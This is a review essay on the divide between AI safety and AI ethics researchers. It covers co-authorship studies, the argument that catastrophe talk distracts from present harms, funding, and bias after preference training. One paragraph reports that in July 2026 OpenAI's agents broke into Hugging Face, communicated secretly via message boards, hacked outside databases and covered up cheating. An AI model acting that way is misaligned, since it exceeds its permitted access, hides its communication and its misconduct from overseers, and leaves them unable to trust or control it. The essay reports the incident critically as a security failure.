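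Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to assign each paper to a field. They divided the number of safety keywords in the paper by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper on the hiring agent that mentioned only "reward hacking" would score 1 and count as pure safety. If it also mentioned "algorithmic bias", it would score 0.5 and count as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together. They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper in the collection.

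Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with people from one's own group. They report that 83.1% of links join two authors from the same field. For safety authors alone the figure is 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%.

Simple arithmetic explains why the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. If there are 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, and these are 26.5% of the safety authors' links, there must be about 277 links between two safety authors. If they are also 31.8% of the ethics authors' links, there must be about 214 between two ethics authors. That makes 491 of the 591 links within a field, or 83.1%. The calculation works only if it leaves out links to mixed authors. The same calculation also reproduces the 71.2% that Roytburg and Miller report for a similar network of papers, so they almost certainly left the mixed cases out.

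Of the 4,564 people with two or more papers, 51% had a mixed score, 27% were pure safety and 22% pure ethics. The 83.1% figure covers only links between specialists, meaning people in the two pure groups, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that over 80% of all collaborations occur within one field or the other. Specialists do tend to work within their own field, since only about half of these links would stay within a field if they chose co-authors without regard to it.

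The 51% should also be treated with some caution. An author counts as mixed after a single mixed paper, and one phrase can match both keyword lists because "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller added the language model for this reason, and in a sample of 120, its decisions matched those of each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time. However, they used the model only to choose which papers to keep, and still split them into safety, ethics and mixed by counting keywords.

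Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people account for most of the connections between the two fields. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, although their detailed results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The concentration therefore comes almost entirely from some researchers having far more co-authors than others, rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

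The distance they measured is also less striking than it first appears. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, against 21.5% if the labels were random. But the figure is only 15.0% for ethics–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% for safety–safety pairs. An ethics specialist is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety specialist than of another ethics specialist. This looks more like one fairly tight group and one loose one than two tight groups.

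The real gap may still be wider than the conference data suggest. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, papers posted online before peer review, to limit the data to reviewed work and avoid counting papers twice. That excludes a good deal of safety research. The head of Apollo Research, a safety non-profit, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very slow for research on the newest models. Some researchers post their findings mainly on LessWrong, an internet forum, and they may have fewer ties to ethics researchers than people who attend conferences. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read the other field's work but don't write papers with its researchers. Roytburg and Miller's July 2026 version keeps the same main figures.

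### Who discusses whose ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoid some of these problems by including preprints and reading for content. Their 3,555 papers run to July 2025. About half come from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES, and the rest from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one argument or method. They counted 3 or 4 as high, which gives four "modes of engagement":

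| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Covers both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem | 32 |

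Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total, which excludes 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring doesn't require the omission to be deliberate. A paper on a new fairness measure that never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged. So does an ethics paper that studies preference training, a standard alignment method, unless it also discusses what safety researchers think or connects the two fields' concerns. Most specialised papers in any subject say little about debates in nearby fields, so it is hard to know how bad 95.4% is without a similar figure for another pair of neighbouring fields.

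A language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the reasons justified, which raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

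The model may have found passages that the human readers missed, or its explanations may have persuaded them. Either way, the higher figures no longer measure independent agreement. The check on disengaged papers was also small, covering only 100. Even if all of those were classified correctly, about 3% of the disengaged papers, or roughly 100, could still be in the wrong category. That is a large number given that the other three modes contain only 163 papers in total.

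Ethics papers confront the safety field more often than safety papers confront ethics (26 papers against 6). Some of these ethics papers argue that fears about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others make the distraction argument. Safety papers more often place the two sets of concerns side by side (48 papers against 24) or bridge them (38 against 21), partly because 40% of safety papers mention ethics, while 25% of ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that mention the other field, bridging is about equally common in safety (5.4%) and ethics (4.8%), but confrontation is still more common in ethics (5.5% against 0.9%).

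Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging, but they don't claim it is always best. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions about which evidence counts, though it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work, but it leaves caricatures of the other side uncorrected. Coexistence helps a broad coalition present a shared position to regulators, but problems that belong to both fields may be neglected.

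The fields show some signs of converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the papers year by year and found that the two sets grew more alike, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers' growing use of AI writing tools may have made all papers sound more similar.

### Shared problems and joint work

Researchers in the two fields already study many of the same problems but ask different questions about them. If the hiring agent rejects an applicant, an ethics researcher wants an explanation the applicant can understand and act on, while a safety researcher wants to know what happened inside the model. If the agent switches from ranking applicants for office jobs to ranking them for welding jobs, a safety researcher asks whether its rankings get worse, and an ethics researcher asks whether they become less fair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh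 also find that both fields study unreliable benchmarks, the origins of training data, weak governance and malicious use.

The researchers engage with each other most directly on human values. About 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confronting ones cover reward modelling, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers typically apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow. The confronting papers express doubt that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into a single target.

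Almost nobody does joint work on robustness, the ability of a model to cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. It is a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting papers. At the same rate, about 12 bridging papers would have covered it. Both fields study jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, so a shared topic evidently isn't enough to produce joint work. The pattern for fairness is similar but statistically weaker. Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but are less likely to work on methods for reducing it.

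Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five areas for joint work. The best supported is a shared account of what evaluations can prove. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters on each side discuss this, and they often make the same complaint. One ethics paper objects that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe for truthfulness may instead be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation.

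Another proposal is to map how safeguards from the two fields interfere with each other. A third is to do technical research on models that anyone can download and modify. Safety researchers tend to worry about how people could misuse these models, and ethics researchers about who will control AI if only a few companies can offer it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the research to take both worries into account.

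They also call for work on the collective safety of many AI systems, which only six of the 163 papers discuss. For example, AI hiring agents at different companies might each pass their own tests but all fail in the same way at the same time because they share an underlying model.

The last proposal is to connect public oversight with research on the race between AI developers. Researchers who study the race largely agree that competition weakens precautions. Oversight, including independent audits, is a theme in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that do. It also appears in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront the safety field, so ethics researchers have mostly raised it while arguing with that field.

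These proposals are plausible research topics, but the evidence for them is weaker than the percentages suggest. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the themes and recorded each paper's position, and nobody checked its work against an independent human reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", an approach that brings social science into safety research, because they found its meaning unclear. That approach is one of the most likely places to find people who already work across the divide.

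### Why the groups grew apart

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) traces how people who worried about existential risk built much of their field outside universities. Many were drawn to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

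"Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" identifies four activities that sustain the AI safety community: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Its introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a job at an AI company because of what she reads there. The same community shapes her moral outlook, her career and the research she trusts. Large donations helped the community grow, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later went bankrupt.

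Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the ethics community in depth, so their account can't show that that community is any more open. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that comparable research on AI ethics is largely missing.

Universities also contributed to the separation. According to Transformer, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until recently, and American federal agencies have had little interest in funding it. Non-profits turned to donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of very powerful AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

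Once the field had its own money and places to publish, its members had less reason to go elsewhere. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Skipping those venues saves time but wastes some effort, and researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who study model internals keep rediscovering existing methods.

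A survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many people outside the safety field don't know its basic ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the experts least worried about catastrophe were the least familiar with safety concepts. Not knowing these concepts may have made them less worried, or people who were already worried may have read more about safety, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

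The survey has other limitations. About 10% of the people invited replied, and only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Field writes in the summary that just 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two main claims behind the early warnings about superintelligent machines. But a table in the same paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name, which would mean that at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is unclear, though even 37% would be low for a central idea in the field. Field also compared safety researchers with other AI researchers and engineers, without asking who worked on ethics. The survey therefore shows a gap between safety and the rest of machine learning, which may differ from the gap between safety and ethics.

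Some disagreements would remain even if the researchers knew one another better. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) suggest in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the dispute between the alignment and ethics sides stems partly from a factual disagreement about whether people will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control. The alignment side generally expects this if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics side considers the chance negligible in the foreseeable future. The two sides also have different values, so they could disagree about what to work on first even if they agreed on every probability. The alignment side tends to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas the ethics side gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

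### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues describe these two sides mainly to argue against treating them as camps. They point to open-source developers, security professionals, people outside rich countries and enthusiasts for faster AI development, none of whom fit neatly on either side. People on both sides often support the same regulations and distrust companies' promises to behave responsibly. Bristow and colleagues withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all their claims about what each side believes. But their main point is a fair objection to both bibliometric studies, since sorting papers under two labels can't reveal a third group.

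Field's results also support them. Field finds two worldviews, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. These are patterns of correlation between opinions, and Field counts correlations as low as 0.25, so a person can easily hold some opinions from each. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to study it.

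Both bibliometric studies put alignment research and catastrophic-risk management under one label, which is their most serious limitation for comparing the three kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "AI weaponization", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety category covers both sycophancy and the design of biological weapons. A paper by an alignment researcher and a biosecurity expert would therefore look like collaboration within a single field, although the two may have less training in common than an alignment researcher and someone who measures bias in language models. Biosecurity experts may also publish in journals that neither study covered. There is some evidence about how separate safety and ethics researchers are, but these studies can't show whether alignment researchers ever work with biosecurity experts.

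## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention and money from present harms?

Some of the ethics papers that confront the safety field make the distraction argument. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Only so much attention and money is available for dealing with AI's harms.
2. Warnings about catastrophe take up some of it.
3. Without those warnings, at least part of it would have gone to present harms.
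4. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The third is harder to establish, because it concerns what would have happened without the warnings. Häggström describes two possibilities. If the total amount of attention is fixed, more attention to catastrophe means less for everything else. But the warnings may also make people care more about AI in general, which would increase the total. Suppose catastrophe's share rises from 20% to 40%, and the share for other harms falls from 80% to 60%. Those other harms still get as much attention as before if the total has grown by a third, and more if it has grown further.

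*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more elaborate version of this argument from blogs, news reports and a *Nature* editorial. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention or money away from present harms. They find the claims largely unsupported. On investment, for example, they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and concern about existential risk followed.

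Swoboda and colleagues conclude somewhat more than their evidence supports. A critic's argument needs only one of the four effects, and a lack of evidence that talk of catastrophe causes an effect doesn't show that something else causes it. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. But they concede that some distraction is possible, in practice as well as in principle.

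Much of the disagreement comes from treating attention as a single thing. At least five scarce things are at stake, and the hiring agent can illustrate each of them:

| Scarce thing | How catastrophe could displace concern about the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Public worry | People who read about extinction stop caring whether software rejects applicants unfairly |
| News space | An editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about rejected applicants |
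| Political time | A committee spends its session on bioweapons and never reaches hiring software |
| Research money | A foundation pays for a study of loss of control in place of an audit of hiring software |
| Skilled people | A statistician who could have audited the agent takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities |

Evidence about one row is little help in judging the others. For example, the public might keep worrying about biased hiring while the committee never discusses it.

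### Public worry

The best evidence concerns the first row. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI is capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and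 how much they would matter if they happened.

The headlines about existential risk did change people's minds about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern about immediate harms stayed the same, then, it wasn't because people had ignored what they read. The effects of the same headlines on views of immediate harms were as follows:

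| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
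| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this. Only the first result is clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

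The fall of 0.42 deserves more notice than it usually gets. Its p-value is only slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05, and the fall is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right, since people who have just read about extinction may see biased decisions as less important. The fall didn't recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement, whereas the second asked each to rate only one statement of each kind. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, but the third study included no Britons, so it didn't fully repeat the second.

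The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. The text is more careful, reporting no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* drops this caution and cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is simply untrue.

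They can't show that, because the main analysis uses ratings. A participant can give both extinction and biased hiring a 9, but a foundation that spends more of a fixed budget on one has less for the other. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants weren't the people who draft bills or approve grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulation.

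A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In a 2023 study cited by Häggström, Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias in varying order. Those who thought about safety first gave more support to policies against bias, and no less on the other measures. But if the two groups were about equal in size, a study this small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest distraction effect.

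### What moves people to act

People can worry about a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

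Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them rate every message highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score.

Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, so the results don't divide neatly into present harms and catastrophes. Mass casualties are a standard concern of catastrophic-risk managers, while social-harm evaluators commonly study inequality. Mental health had only three messages, and one unpopular message pulled down its average, so wording can strongly affect a theme's score. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth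 of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they take existential risk seriously themselves. Their finding that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise people is a little more credible for that reason. However, people in their test picked messages they found compelling, which takes much less effort than writing to a member of Congress, so the test doesn't measure action.

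If extinction moves so few people to act, it probably isn't drawing many of them away from campaigns about jobs or children, which counts against a simple distraction argument. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use present harms to get protection from catastrophe. They argue that public anger over a harm such as a chatbot's part in a suicide could produce mandatory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also apply to larger dangers. They admit that such a campaign could end with age limits for chatbots and go no further. It could also leave out harms that make less moving stories, probably including rejected job applications.

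All of this evidence predates September 2026, when extinction became a much bigger news story. According to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, the data scientist David Shor found that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People can express this concern when asked without ranking AI above other problems. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

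### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The news coverage that followed revived the argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms.

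Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says plainly that concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms in an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He thinks people should worry about an apocalypse, but fears that they will be unable to talk about anything else. He would like more discussion of how to encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and of how AI is affecting schools. The experiments are evidence against his claim if he means that the public will stop worrying about jobs. But he may mean that newspapers and politicians give less attention to jobs, which the experiments don't test and for which he offers no figures.

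The Nation points to another neglected harm, which comes from AI that obeys its users. It cites Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting that Israeli forces used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. An audience worried about AI disobeying may overlook what people do with AI that works as intended. This is a reasonable warning about framing, but one example doesn't show that talk of extinction caused the neglect.

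Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry imposed the extinction story and that journalists have done little to question it. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter expressed only shock. Ball objects to the assumption that the people who build a technology must be the best judges of its effects on society.

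Others accuse the companies of deliberate deception. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) identifies three versions: companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from nearer harms, or to get regulations that shut out competitors. He calls all three clearly false.

His evidence about motives is good. In a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology. Several people have left AI companies to give the same warnings, giving up a lot to do so. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down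 the risks of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

The accusations are also hard to reconcile. The *Nature* editorial complained that talk of doom weakens calls for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suits it. A company could want weak rules on bias and strict rules on new competitors, but anyone who makes both accusations needs to show that the company has pursued both goals.

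Alexander has a good answer to the claim that companies are distracting people on purpose, but he doesn't answer the claim that they are doing it by accident. Sincere warnings can take up as much news coverage as cynical ones. Ball's argument about where the story came from is weak, since he himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company. His argument about who gets the airtime now is stronger. The two positions are largely compatible, because the warnings can be sincere and the industry's employees can still have too much influence over which dangers people discuss.

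Sincere warnings of extinction might also draw attention away from other catastrophes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how the agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Anyone worried about attacks on critical systems could learn from this documented security failure without accepting any claim about superintelligence. Yet Coxon's resignation, which revealed no comparable event, made a far bigger impression on the public.

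That comparison shows what kind of story does well in the news, but it is weak evidence of displacement. Coxon resigned nearly two months after the attack, so his warning can't have caused newspapers to give the attack so little space in July. The attack also did no known harm to ordinary people, and stories about hacking are common. A better test would count articles about bias, jobs, cyberattacks and extinction before and after 8 September, and allow for the overall growth of AI coverage.

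In the abstract of his 2026 chapter, Häggström attributes the perceived conflict mainly to misunderstandings and suggests that both sides should unite against people who want to speed up AI development. He is more cautious in his 2024 draft, where he describes the evidence on whether attention to safety takes resources from ethics as inconclusive. He also says that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethicists, which agrees with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that more of the confrontational papers come from that side. But people who already have attention have little reason to ask for it, so one would expect this imbalance whether or not the ethicists are right.

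Misunderstanding can't explain the whole dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how serious the danger is. Measuring how much attention has shifted therefore can't settle how much should shift. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on that risk is wasted even if none of it would have gone to work on bias. If there is a real chance of extinction, moving some money away from work on present harms might be justified.

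### Lawmakers' time

Politicians have continued to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in 2024. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain said policymakers must not let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them from immediate problems. The committee also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

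These examples show that concern about catastrophe hasn't displaced every other issue. It may still have displaced some, but we can't tell because nobody knows which bills would otherwise have passed. Even when an order mentions both bias and bioweapons, officials may also spend most of their time on one of them.

International bodies provide better examples of narrowing. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that summits naturally concentrate on global problems, much as climate summits deal with warming before local air pollution. That is a fair point about one meeting, but it applies less well to the *International AI Safety Report*, which dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition. Whether anything was lost depends on whether the bodies that still cover those subjects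 have comparable money, expertise and access to governments. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites, argue that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible in this way.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in AI safety spent years talking mainly to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, and made less effort to reach everyone else. If concern about catastrophe displaces other subjects, it may do so in those conversations without changing public opinion, so surveys of the public would miss most of the effect.

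### Money and people

Both Häggström and Swoboda et al. rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked at what happened to work on present harms after the two open letters of that spring. Searches for AI ethics advocates and organisations held steady or rose. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the effect of general interest in AI. Most estimates of the existential-risk effect were close to zero, but the estimate was positive for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and negative for copyright. ChatGPT had made so many people curious about AI that no simple model can fully separate the two effects.

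Funders didn't abandon the field either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of talk about existential risk. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may partly reflect priorities from before the letters. The grants are also three years old and too few to show what happened to the field as a whole.

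No sound current figures divide spending among alignment research, social-harm evaluation and catastrophic-risk management, and the available numbers are too different to compare. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The same funder's total of $205 million since January 2024 isn't split between alignment and catastrophic risk. Grant totals also leave out what companies pay their own alignment staff, and much fairness research is done in ordinary university posts.

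Spending on present problems is just as hard to add up. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, and a $200 million health and farming programme from Anthropic and the Gates Foundation. Both concern people's present welfare, but neither funds tests of whether AI systems discriminate.

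Even good totals would show only the size of the gap, but the distraction argument depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, have given more than $4 billion to all causes. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share has gone to global health, including work on malaria and clean water. If they stopped funding work on AI catastrophe, the money might well go to malaria, which wouldn't help the people who audit hiring software. Displacement is more plausible at a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research, where the same officials choose between work on catastrophe and work on present harms.

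The pool of private money can also grow. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major safety donors, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth tied to the AI industry. If so, they can give more when AI companies become more valuable, without taking any money from the Ford Foundation. The growth would still favour the causes they already support, so social-harm evaluators could keep all their funding but have a shrinking share of the total.

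Skilled people may be scarcer than money, but none of these writers gives figures on careers. A study would have to follow researchers over several years and record what those who moved into work on catastrophe had done before. The two kinds of work probably compete little for some specialists, such as virologists, few of whom would otherwise audit hiring software. Competition is likely to be stronger for statisticians, software engineers and specialists in testing models, who could do either job and whom AI companies can pay far more than a university or a civil rights group can.

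## Does training a model on human preferences reduce social harm?

Competition for statisticians and engineers would matter less if alignment research also reduced social harm. Preference training is the technique most likely to do that. Raters tend to mark down slurs and insults, so a model trained on their choices should produce fewer, and on the whole it does. But raters can't mark down a prejudice they never see, and they sometimes reward answers that are bad for them.

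### Fewer toxic answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported some of the first results in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. InstructGPT had also become better at following instructions, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's. On two standard tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

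Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found a clearer improvement in what models say when asked directly about African Americans. They scored the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average was 0.22 for GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which was.

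These gains matter because a chatbot that insults people harms them even if it never makes decisions about them. But the hiring agent does most of its harm through decisions, and a model that writes politely about a group can still rank its members lower.

### Prejudice against a dialect

The clearest evidence of this concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. Researchers usually compare it with Standard American English.

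An early warning came from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), which tried four ways of removing toxic language from the output of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its output as it generated text, and the last produced ten answers and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four methods depend on comments that people labelled as toxic or harmless, though none is preference training.

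All four methods reduced toxicity. Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on mainstream English, and strong use of the other steering method raised that ratio to almost 400, making the model useless to anyone who writes in the dialect. In a smaller test with 100 prompts, crowdworkers found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

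The problem came from the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Comments that mention minorities are also labeled toxic unusually often, because many abusive comments target them. The methods learned to avoid the dialect and mentions of these groups along with the abuse, and applying the methods more strongly made this worse.

To look for a less visible problem, Hofmann and colleagues paired tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with translations into Standard American English. They asked 12 models what the writer was like, without mentioning race. This is a version of the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings of the same content in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers.

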